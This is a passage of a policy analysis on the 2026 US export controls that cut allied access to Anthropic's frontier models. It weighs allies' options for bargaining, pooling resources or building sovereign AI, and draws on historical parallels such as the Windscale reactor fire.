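A third explanation rests on a remark by Senator Mark Warner, who said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* treats this as the reason for the controls. But according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), an American official replied that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks.

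### What allies lost

The directive made no exception for close allies and barred citizens of all four of America's Five Eyes partners. Later in June, the Five Eyes governments jointly warned that frontier models could change cyberattacks and cyber defence within months. Four of the five governments could not use the two models at the time. The directive also shut out the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had spent part of the previous weeks helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards before the model's release.

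Some American agencies lost the models too. Defense One's sources said that parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. If the American government had wanted to gain an advantage over its allies, it probably would not have cut off its own code-breakers.

The cutoff also disrupted businesses that worked across borders. Legion, a legal software start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK. The lawyer Fiona Phillips told the same outlet that controls on goods such as chips usually set out the restrictions in advance, so companies can plan around them. The June control came with almost no notice and depended on a user's nationality, regardless of location.

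Still, the practical loss was small. No hospital or ministry could have reorganised its work around Fable 5 in three days, and older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept running. In the earlier calculation of an ally's decision, the June cutoff raised p, the chance of a cutoff that an ally has to plan for, while L, the damage from losing access, stayed low. The theory is mainly about the loss of a model that a country has come to depend on. That has not happened yet, so a mild reaction to the June cutoff would be weak evidence of how allies would respond to such a loss.

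### Americans first

The order in which users regained access also mattered to allies. On 26 June Washington let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the arrangement as a "fragile truce". Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, domestic and foreign.

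OpenAI had meanwhile avoided a directive by complying in advance. When it announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited the model, at the government's request, to a few partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch on 8 July. Most American companies also had to wait, so the delay was not aimed at foreigners.

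Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only for American organisations. It was the first Anthropic model that Britain's AI Security Institute could not test before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, ahead of its release.

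That reply became harder to defend on 24 September, when the White House's request to put American testing first became public. According to Stan, a senior official said that Washington wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The request resembled the June order, under which the American government sees a model before anyone else. The official also described testing first as existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, the American government had either reviewed GPT-6 Astra before the British did or applied the policy unevenly.

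Britain lobbied the American government. Butcher (2026), citing the Telegraph in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with privately persuading Washington to let the institute see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again. The Straits Times took the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

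| Date in 2026 | American organisations | Organisations in allied countries |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 partners start using Mythos Preview | Diplomats complain of exclusion |
| 2 June | More partners join | Partners in over a dozen countries join |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for a few | Fable 5 for the public |
| 12 June | Both models off | Both models off |
| 26 June | Some regain Mythos 5 | Both models still off |
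| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5 returns, with wider use of Mythos 5 under negotiation |
| 1 September | Approved partners get Mythos 5.1 | No access to Mythos 5.1, even for British testers |
| 11 October | No change | Press reports that British testing can resume |

Allies' access now depends partly on a framework they cannot read, because the administration has not published it. Officials reportedly finished it in early August, close to the deadline in the June order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that after the June directive no company can safely treat the framework as voluntary, so it amounts to a licensing system without a law behind it. Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, later wrote *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which includes the question of whether the framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments.

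Britain's experience suggests that it contains no absolute ban, or at least none that officials cannot waive. The institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. But the White House granted Britain's waiver in October after a minister lobbied for it, and could take access away again as quickly as it did in September. Countries with less influence in Washington may not get a waiver.

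Public models may also be well behind the frontier. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the report is right, an ally could have the same access as any American customer and still have much weaker models than the companies do. The American government might see the stronger models during its early reviews, but an allied government would have to be invited.

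### What allies asked for

The G7 leaders happened to meet at Evian in France days after the directive. They discussed a "trusted partner" status, a phrase from the June order, which used it for the organisations chosen for early access. Allies were therefore asking for a place in a scheme that Washington had designed before the cutoff. RUSI says the leaders and company heads at the summit did not discuss the directive itself and reached no firm conclusion. Reiners, writing in October, found that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since.

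The European Union had a better chance to bargain two weeks later, when it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to build supply chains for chips, minerals and AI that do not depend on China. Washington needs European help with critical minerals, and it wanted the EU to sign. France dropped its objection after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chip-making machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

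Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and AI models, but Reiners reports that he did not get even an informal one. In terms of alliance theory, the EU had obtained some protection against entrapment in American policy towards China, but none against abandonment. The EU still signed, which suggests that it was not about to leave its American suppliers and that European governments thought they had more influence as members than as outsiders.

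By October the EU was also preparing a partnership pact with Canada, which Reiners interprets as an attempt to strengthen their bargaining position and look for alternatives to American AI. The two had signed a defence partnership in June 2025, so they were already moving closer together before anyone lost access to Fable 5.

Britain's actions suggest the same. After the country regained early access, Narayan was due to announce in October that the government would use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyberattacks. No British company makes a frontier model, so this will probably mean relying more on American ones. When presenting a paper on the June events, the University of Surrey recommended that Britain seek guarantees from the American government instead of relying on commercial contracts.

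All this fits the earlier prediction that allies with little chance of building a frontier system will look for better terms, other partners or other suppliers. We can't tell from it whether they would build one if they could.

### What they were already building

European politicians reacted strongly in public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Four days after the directive, Fortune published *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Kerry, who quotes both, adds that some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Nearly all of those projects must have begun before the directive, because Kerry published the count on 1 July, less than three weeks after it, and governments cannot approve and fund that many projects so quickly.

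The dates of the best-known programmes lead to the same conclusion.

| Who | Programme or move | Was it under way before 12 June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Technology sovereignty package | Yes. The Commission promised its central law in April 2025 |
| European Union | Entry into Pax Silica | Probably, since France's objections had to be settled first |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million | Yes, from 2025 |
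| Britain | Industry coalition's "fully sovereign" model | Probably, given how soon the partners announced it |
| South Korea | Competition to build national models | Yes. The government chose five teams in August 2025 |
| Japan | About one trillion yen for domestic AI | Yes. Plans were public by December 2025 |
| EU and Canada | Partnership pact | Partly. Closer ties date from 2025 |

The European package is the clearest case of good timing that looks like cause and effect. It includes an open-source strategy and the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier AI needs. The Commission had announced the Act fourteen months before the directive, though RUSI mentions the package among the moves towards sovereignty that the American restrictions could encourage. The June cutoff may have improved the Act's chance of getting through the European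 Parliament and the member governments, because supporters can now cite it as a real example. The American refusal of computer licences in the 1960s helped supporters of the French Plan Calcul in much the same way.

The British coalition that includes BAE Systems and Babcock announced its plan for a sovereign frontier model in June. Defence companies of that size seldom agree on a joint project within days, so the idea almost certainly came before the directive. The model is distinct from the government's £500 million for sovereign AI, which ministers committed in 2025. That sum is the whole budget of the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies and research in general, so it doesn't indicate what the state would pay for the coalition's model.

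Before the cutoff, South Korea had gone furthest in building its own models. In 2025 its government gave five teams, led by companies such as Naver, LG and SK Telecom, access to scarce chips and began eliminating the weaker ones in rounds. On 2 June Anthropic admitted South Korean organisations, among others, to Glasswing. The country was therefore gaining access to the best American model while building its own, which counts against the simple view that access removes the wish to build. But its programme also had commercial aims, and nobody knows whether the government would have spent more without the American models.

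Japan planned to spend its money over five years on a domestic model and the computers to train it, with private companies doing the work. A five-year budget shows that the government expected to want its own AI regardless of Washington's month-to-month decisions. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dealt mainly with data centres, skills and the use of AI, and did not include a national frontier model. The USSC's advice to bargain for priority access and Richard Marles's wish to "build some agency" were both compatible with that plan.

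The cutoff may still have affected building. Most governments set budgets once a year, so the 2027 budgets are the first that could fully reflect it. France's first nuclear test also came more than three years after the Suez crisis, although Suez had changed ministers' minds within weeks. Increased spending on an existing programme would be stronger evidence of an effect than a new name or a speech, especially if officials had previously planned to spend less.

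### A turning point or a misunderstanding?

Kerry believes the directive did lasting damage. As acting secretary of commerce in 2013, Kerry dealt with the reaction to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to them, which alarmed everyone else. The June directive likewise sorted people by nationality, and in Kerry's view it branded allies as adversaries. RUSI sees the directive as the clearest sign yet that national security officials, working largely out of sight, will decide who may use frontier AI. It expects the restrictions to push some countries towards building their own models and others towards openly published ones, many of them Chinese, but doubts that the first group will become genuinely independent.

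Reiners thinks Europeans misread the cutoff as coercion. Reiners argues that officials panicked over an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool, and that Washington could coerce its allies in ways that did less harm to its most profitable companies. The details mostly support this. The administration's directive demanded nothing of allies, Americans and parts of the NSA lost the models too, and the administration lifted the controls when the company changed a filter. Reiners still wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access, because their fear is affecting policy whether or not it is justified.

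An ally may take little comfort from the explanation that nobody meant to harm it. That explanation gives the ally less reason to expect threats, but at least as much reason to keep a backup. Britain lost Skybolt without any American plot, and no ally has influence over a dispute between an American company and the American government. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February over military use of its models.

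In *Locked Down*, the writer Anton Leicht partly defends treating AI as a security matter. Leicht argues that the risks are real, so governments should take them seriously, but should divide the power to act on them between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. Such a system could respond to a sudden scare without giving a few officials all the power, and would probably make another cutoff like June's less likely. But most of these checks would operate inside the United States, and allies would still have no vote.

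American officials disagree about whether allied independence is a problem. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, has called digital sovereignty a trap, a view Reiners summarises as dismissing Europe's ambitions as backward and counterproductive. Four months before the cutoff, however, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered at a summit in India to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy". Helberg's view has some merit, given how the Plan Calcul turned out. An ally that buys a weak national model to spite Washington could leave its own hospitals and companies worse off. But according to Reiners, Helberg did not address in his post why Europeans wanted sovereignty.

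The administration's policy towards China also weakens Helberg's case. In 2025 it relaxed controls on the sale of Nvidia chips there, reasoning that a refusal would only give the market to Huawei. In doing so, it admitted that withholding technology can create a competitor. Europe has no company comparable to Huawei, so withholding American models would probably not produce a European frontier developer soon, but it could lead Europeans to buy Chinese models, which Reiners describes as comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run.

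The Snowden affair gives some idea of how long such distrust lasts and what it leads to. The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, yet the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on sending data to America, and Europeans are still promoting a "EuroStack" of their own technology. But Angela Merkel's call for a European internet produced little, and American companies still dominate Europe's cloud computing market. European governments have been much more willing to regulate American suppliers, and to make them store data locally, than to pay for replacements.

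## Can an ally build a frontier system, and what else can it do?

A cutoff can make an ally want its own frontier model without making it more able to build one. The ally's decision in the earlier calculation also depended on C, the cost of trying, and s, the chance of success. No American ally has reached the frontier, so estimates of C and s are based on what American companies spend and on plans that nobody has carried out.

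### What would it cost?

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), published within days of the June cutoff, estimates that a group of democracies could create one frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years, with governments paying most of the cost.

| Item | Leicht's estimate, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
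| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the project's own are ready | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |

He calls the total an "informed guess" and describes the staff bill as speculation. He warns that his numbers for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, though he thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

More than half the total depends on the assumption that the project needs about as much computing power as one large American developer already plans to add. The project would have few customers to serve at first but more research to do. Leicht estimates that this much computing power would take about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors.

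Some of the smaller items don't add up, though the mistakes matter little compared with the cost of the chips. He allows $3 billion for energy, but 5.5 gigawatts for a year at $100 per megawatt-hour would cost about $4.8 billion, so he must expect most of the chips to arrive late. He also sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to less than $5 billion over four years.

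Other estimates are far lower because they measure something narrower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Those figures cover one run and one cluster, but a developer also pays for staff, failed experiments and the next generation of models. The memo repeats a warning that the method behind its figures has significant limitations, and it cites a forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. A group of allies might therefore match the frontier once for tens of billions of dollars, but staying there could cost hundreds of billions.

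Governments have committed much less. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a research laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It will combine public computers with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over 1 billion euros and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That initial funding is less than a four-hundredth of the *Moonshot* budget. In June Leicht was already complaining that the Commission had watered down a "frontier AI initiative", so some version of the idea predates the cutoff.

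The EU's plan for "gigafactories" is bigger. It calls for seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The minimum total of 700,000 chips is under a quarter of what the *Moonshot* project needs. The Commission is offering 10 billion euros and hopes to attract another 20 billion from companies (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Only about 1 billion was committed when bidding opened in July (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Nineteen EU countries also plan to put over 10 billion euros into industrial AI (Krempl 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). All three schemes together come to about $47 billion, including the company investment the Commission hopes to attract.

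### Chips from an American company

At the beginning of 2026, Europe had working AI chips equivalent to about 123,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, while the United States had the equivalent of roughly 1.4 million. In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) expect Europe to reach around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe's total would grow faster in percentage terms, but the gap would widen from about 1.3 million to 16 million. A Blackwell chip does the work of more than two H100s, so Europe's projected total for 2030 would be about half of what the *Moonshot* project needs.

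An ally with enough money would still need American permission to buy Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia is an American company and the Commerce Department can require export licences. Leicht doubts that an administration that restricted frontier models would willingly let allies buy the chips to reproduce them. He sees some hope in Nvidia, which wants more customers and has influence in Washington, and in the likelihood that American officials won't take the project seriously, though they would take it more seriously as it began to succeed.

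The American government became more willing to share nuclear weapons information as Britain got closer to a hydrogen bomb, and it could not have stopped Britain by withholding a component. But if an ally's AI project depends on American chips, Washington could stop the project as it nears success instead of sharing.

The chip rule of November 2026 shows how a supplier can slow builders even when they are not its target. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent users from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,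 Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China. The rule exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent company, as long as the exporter reports the sale.

An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. Malaysia can still get data centres, but it will find it harder to get ones it controls. Thailand is on the list despite being an American treaty ally, and so is Brazil despite its formal status as a major non-NATO ally. The five countries listed do not include any EU member, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia or Canada.

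Another part of the rule, which applies worldwide, requires a licence for chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which is small for a modern data centre. An allied company that planned to pay for its chips partly by renting them to Chinese customers would need American consent.

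American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule restricts some of these rentals, and Congress may restrict more. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in January, that would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to American technology. If the bill became law, an ally could lose access to the computers it was renting while it built its own.

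The rule also formally ended most of the Biden administration's 2025 system, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing that May. Close allies no longer have to worry that the system's caps on other countries will be extended to them, but they have also lost its written promise of preferential treatment.

### People, money and power

Leicht would hire mainly people who have worked for American frontier developers, because they know methods that the companies don't publish. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Hiring them would be expensive, because about seven founders would each need a guaranteed package worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the project would have to compensate everyone it hired for the shares they gave up by leaving their companies. He expects this approach to stop working as American developers let fewer employees see the whole of their work.

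Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers work in or originally came from countries other than the United States and China, and they think an inspiring project could draw many of them home. But the 87 include people who left home decades ago and built careers in California. High citation counts also often reflect older work, whereas a new project needs people who have recently trained very large models. The memo itself mentions that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips, partly because it lacked leading researchers.

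Raising the capital would be difficult mainly for political reasons. Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, or about half a per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely founding members. For a country paying alone, it would take about 2.5% of annual output in Germany, 7% in Australia or nearly a fifth in Sweden. Private investors in these countries could not cover the cost, so finance ministers would have to ask voters to back a technology that many of them fear. The $80 billion for political support, which Leicht calls a package of bribes, would pay for cheaper electricity, compensation for people harmed by the project and grants to regions with data centres.

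Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. Supply may be a smaller problem than price. Leicht suggests spreading data centres across places with spare electricity, such as Scandinavia, Spain, Portugal, Australia and the French nuclear grid. He points out that Germany, which is usually slow to build, built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

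### AI agents that do AI research

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write code, run experiments and report the results. A laboratory with better agents can therefore improve its next model faster, which in turn gives it better agents. Suppose an American developer's internal agents let it do in one year what would take three years without agents, while an ally's laboratory rents weaker agents that let it do two years' work. Even if they started level, the ally would be a year's work behind after twelve months.

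The ally would also be renting those agents from its rivals. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and that other companies may do the same. His $3 billion is meant to buy access for the first eighteen months, until the project has useful agents of its own. He hopes that one American company will want the business, or that the project can sign a contract before the US government realises it might succeed.

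So withholding makes the ally more eager to build but also takes away some of the tools it would build with. In the invented example from the theory, an attempt was worth 540 to an ally with unreliable access and cost 500. If losing American agents cut its chance of success from 30% to 20%, the attempt would be worth only 360, and the ally would not build unless it thought the chance of a cutoff was above 83%.

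The disadvantage may not be permanent. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and a laboratory can train its model on a stronger model's answers. These all help a follower catch up, but less so when companies don't release their strongest models.

### The case for pooling

The argument for a joint project is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. Running costs rise with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", should share the cost of training, along with researchers, specialised data and the cost of having experts label it. They think none of these countries could keep up with the frontier alone without something like a wartime economy.

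They also propose concentrating on areas where size matters less, such as new approaches to reasoning and models reliable enough for sensitive government work. Leicht considers such research worthwhile but unlikely to succeed, since an American company with more chips would probably find a better approach first. His project would instead copy methods known to work.

Until recently, countries could not easily share a training run, because thousands of chips had to be in one place to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods reduce this traffic. In a common version, each data centre trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine what the copies have learned and continue from there. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele find that this would help Europe get electricity, because utilities are more willing to connect several smaller sites than one enormous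 one, and the applications can go through different national queues at the same time. It would also help politically, because more governments could host part of the project. Europe could combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier training, though it would not gain any chips.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge in *Access is Not Safety* that the newest methods remain unproven at the size of the largest models. In *Federated Training of a 32B-Parameter LLM Across Heterogeneous European HPCs*, EuroHPC JU describes a test that would train a model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, across European supercomputers. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an openly published Chinese model, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many.

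A joint project would especially suit small countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that Sweden could not sustain frontier development alone but could contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and funding to a small founding group. In return, it would get guaranteed access to the model and a say in how the developers train and control it.

### Why a joint project might fall apart

The United States could offer one member a better deal to leave. Leicht imagines Britain being offered large American data centres and exemption from export controls, and doubts it would refuse. He also thinks Japan, South Korea and Britain are unlikely to join reliably at the start because they value American security guarantees too much. That would exclude useful members, since Japan and South Korea hold important positions in the chip supply chain. He proposes making members hand over most of their money,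 staff and computers in advance, on terms that prevent them from taking anything back. But the governments that would accept those terms are probably the least likely to leave anyway.

Joint projects can also be slow. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that earlier ones have been held back by the time it took to reach consensus, and they would let appointed managers run the laboratory while member states supervise. Leicht similarly wants a structure like a private company's, with a senior official from each country to deal with that country's government. Under either arrangement, governments would still fight over where to put data centres and jobs. European governments took years to agree on the Ariane rocket, and did so only after France had accepted most of the cost, whereas a frontier AI model can be out of date within months.

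Europe's small share of the world's computing power is harder to fix with good management. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share at 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Their 2025 plan relied partly on five gigafactories being ready by 2027, but the Commission didn't open bidding until July 2026. The think tank interface argues that the Commission emphasizes computing so heavily that it seems to treat a shortage of chips as the main reason Europe has fallen behind. If that criticism is right, a European laboratory could get the chips it needs and still lack customers or capital.

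Leicht also disagrees with Abecassis and colleagues about the value of partial success. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership that never reached the frontier would still bring researchers home, produce good data and strengthen local companies. Leicht thinks a project that misses the frontier fails to solve the problem that justified it. The French Plan Calcul suggests that both views can be true. It left a respected research institute, but France went on buying American computers.

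### Settling for second best

A cheaper goal is to build a fast-follower, a developer that stays a roughly constant number of months behind the frontier. Mistral has tried to be one, but McNeil reports that it has not kept pace with the leading American and Chinese companies. Leicht argues that a fast-follower is never the right answer to American withholding. If the US withholds its best models, second-best ones won't protect an ally, and followers won't be able to see what they are supposed to copy. If the US shares its best models, the ally can import them.

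This leaves out the case that has actually happened, in which allies lost two models for eighteen days until Washington lifted the controls. During an interruption like that, a hospital or tax office mainly needs an adequate system that keeps running. Europe built Galileo partly in case it lost access to GPS, and Galileo proved useful as a second signal without replacing GPS. Leicht does accept that fast-followers are useful where a customer has secret data or doesn't need frontier performance. They are still expensive, because a government has to keep subsidising them while their American competitors reinvest much larger revenues.

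Chinese open-weight models cost an ally far less, and nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that they trail closed models by about three months on some capabilities and more than six months overall. After the June cutoff, Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, told Axios that much of the world would probably come to prefer these models, "at least on the margin" (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*). Emily Weinstein, also formerly of the Commerce Department, warned that China can offer cheap computing infrastructure along with the models. Countries that accept both could become as dependent on Chinese suppliers as they once were on American ones.

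Open weights also have limits as a long-term plan. Some licences forbid certain uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military work. Abecassis and colleagues expect that governments will press developers to stop publishing models once they become dangerous enough. An ally would then still have the last version it had downloaded, but that version would become less useful each year, especially against attackers with newer models.

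Buying from several American developers is easier still, and would have helped in June, when the directive covered only Anthropic. But two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so an ally that buys from several American companies still depends on the US government.

| Response | If one American developer withdraws | If Washington restricts them all |
|---|---|---|
| Several American suppliers | Good protection | None |
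| Chinese open-weight models | Existing copies keep working | Existing copies keep working |
| A domestic fast-follower | Keeps working, with weaker models | Keeps working while it can get chips |
| Supply-chain pressure | Little use | Might shorten the cutoff or prevent it |

### Bargaining with ASML

ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, advise the EU to seek "strategic indispensability" through assets like this instead of trying to control every part of AI. A supplier is less likely to cut off an ally that can hurt it in return, and the ally doesn't need its own frontier model to do that.

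Leicht would use the same assets to protect the joint project's supply of American chips. If Washington stopped selling chips to the project, the members would restrict supplies of chip-making machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. Nvidia would suffer quickly and would presumably lobby for a settlement. He thinks the threat could work because the Americans would only have to keep selling something they already sell, but he also calls it a highly risky bet. A coalition that used its best leverage to protect its chip supply would have little left to bargain with for access to American models.

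The threat is weaker than ASML's monopoly suggests. Chip factories could keep using their existing machines for some time, so a ban on new ones would take effect slowly, while Washington could cut off a hosted model within hours. ASML also relies on American components, including light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against the company. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain. That leverage is probably most useful before a dispute, as a reason for American officials to consult Europe first.

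### The Australian argument against building

Australia has no equivalent of ASML. The USSC, a think tank, argues that Australia also has few advantages in developing frontier models, and should invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised data for training AI. These would give the US government and American companies a reason to want Australia as a partner, and would be useful whichever models Australians use. The USSC adds that having the best model matters a great deal in national security. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, and a weaker Australian model would not have made up for that delay.

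The USSC's argument about cost is incomplete. It cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027, which Australia could easily afford. Australia could not easily afford the whole programme around that training run, repeated for each new generation, which would cost 7% of its output every year on the *Moonshot* estimate. The USSC's conclusion therefore has stronger support than the figure it cites, though it applies only to Australia building alone. Leicht counts Australia among the probable founders of a joint project, partly because it has room and renewable power for data centres.

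### What each kind of ally would probably do

A large ally such as France or Germany will probably respond to withholding by funding a European developer that stays behind the frontier, while its companies keep buying American models. It has enough money, engineers and domestic customers to keep such a developer in business, and national pride and industrial policy give it further reasons to. EFAI and the gigafactories fit this pattern. A serious attempt at the frontier would need perhaps ten times as much money as all the current European schemes hope to raise. Politicians seldom find that much without an emergency, and losing access for eighteen days to a model that had been on sale for three days was not an emergency.

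Medium-sized allies, such as Australia and Canada, are more likely to bargain. They can offer minerals, sites for data centres or skilled testers, and spend modestly on domestic AI as a fallback. Britain and South Korea could afford to spend more, but they depend on the United States for defence and have more to lose from an open break. South Korea is the most likely exception to this pattern, since it makes memory chips that American developers need and already has several teams building models. Even so, its government has reason to present a national model as industrial policy, not as a rival to American AI.

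A small ally such as Sweden or New Zealand cannot credibly threaten to build its own frontier system. If it loses access to American models, it will probably switch much of its ordinary work to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and wait to regain access. It might also join a European project led by someone else. Its government may refuse to use Chinese models in defence or intelligence. Those services would then have to use whatever older American or European models they could still run.

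These predictions would change most for large allies, and only if Washington withheld models for a long time while still selling chips. Germany and France would then have a strong reason to build their own models and the means to start. If Washington withheld chips too, they would have an even stronger reason, but they would have to rely on the chips already in Europe.

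## Are independent programmes less safe?

A state that builds a dangerous technology on its own has to discover many of the hazards itself, usually with less money and fewer experts than the country that built it first. Danzig (2018) warned in *Technology roulette* that as powerful technologies spread, they reach actors whose safety standards may be lower. If Danzig is right, refusing an ally the best American model could lead it to build a more dangerous one. Britain's plutonium reactors are the best-known case of an American ally taking such risks.

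### The fire at Windscale

Because of the 1946 Act, British engineers built and ran the two reactors at Windscale, known as piles, with little American help. The piles started up in 1950 and 1951, according to Hampshire's *The story of the Windscale Piles* (2022). Each was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels full of uranium in aluminium cans.

The Americans cooled their plutonium reactors with water. In Britain, the only site that seemed suitable for this would have needed a purification plant, which might have delayed the project by two years. Engineers also feared that a water-cooled reactor could run out of control if it lost its water, so they blew air through the core and up a tall chimney instead. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that a young physicist, Terence Price, worked out what would happen if the fuel caught fire. The chairman of the design committee told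 him that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Sir John Cockcroft, who directed atomic research, insisted on filters anyway, but the chimneys were so far along by then that the filters had to go on top.

Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. The Americans had warned about this, but the British had little experience of it. British operators released the energy by periodically heating the core and letting it cool.

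By 1957 Windscale also had to make tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that increases a bomb's power. Ministers expected a nuclear test ban as early as 1958, which left no time to build a separate reactor, so staff put cartridges of lithium and magnesium, both highly flammable, into Pile 1 among the uranium. After the disappointing hydrogen bomb test in May, the weapons designers wanted far more tritium. Windscale trimmed the cooling fins on the cartridges, which made the core hotter, and packed more material into each one. Managers dismissed warnings from technical staff. The changes also moved the hottest parts of the core away from the instruments that measured its temperature.

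On 7 October operators began a routine release of stored energy. Most of the core seemed to be cooling too early, so they heated it again the next day. On 10 October they saw the temperature rising and turned up the fans, which fed a fire they did not know about. When two men finally looked into a channel, they saw that the fuel was red hot. At the fire's peak, 11 tons of uranium were burning. Carbon dioxide failed to put it out, so Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, risked an explosion by pumping in water. The fire went out after he also shut off the air.

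Sir William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, chaired the inquiry. It concluded that the second heating had come too soon and too quickly, and that a uranium can had probably failed first, though it could not rule out a lithium-magnesium cartridge. The rush for tritium therefore made the reactor more dangerous but may not have started the fire. Other failings would have been dangerous even without a deadline. The piles had too few instruments, and the written instructions for this difficult procedure were a memo of under a hundred words.

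The filters caught much of the radioactive dust but let through a large amount of iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Children who drank local milk faced the greatest danger. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) puts the iodine release at 1,800 terabecquerels, more than twice an older estimate. Officials banned milk from the worst-affected coast for about six weeks and poured some three million litres down drains.

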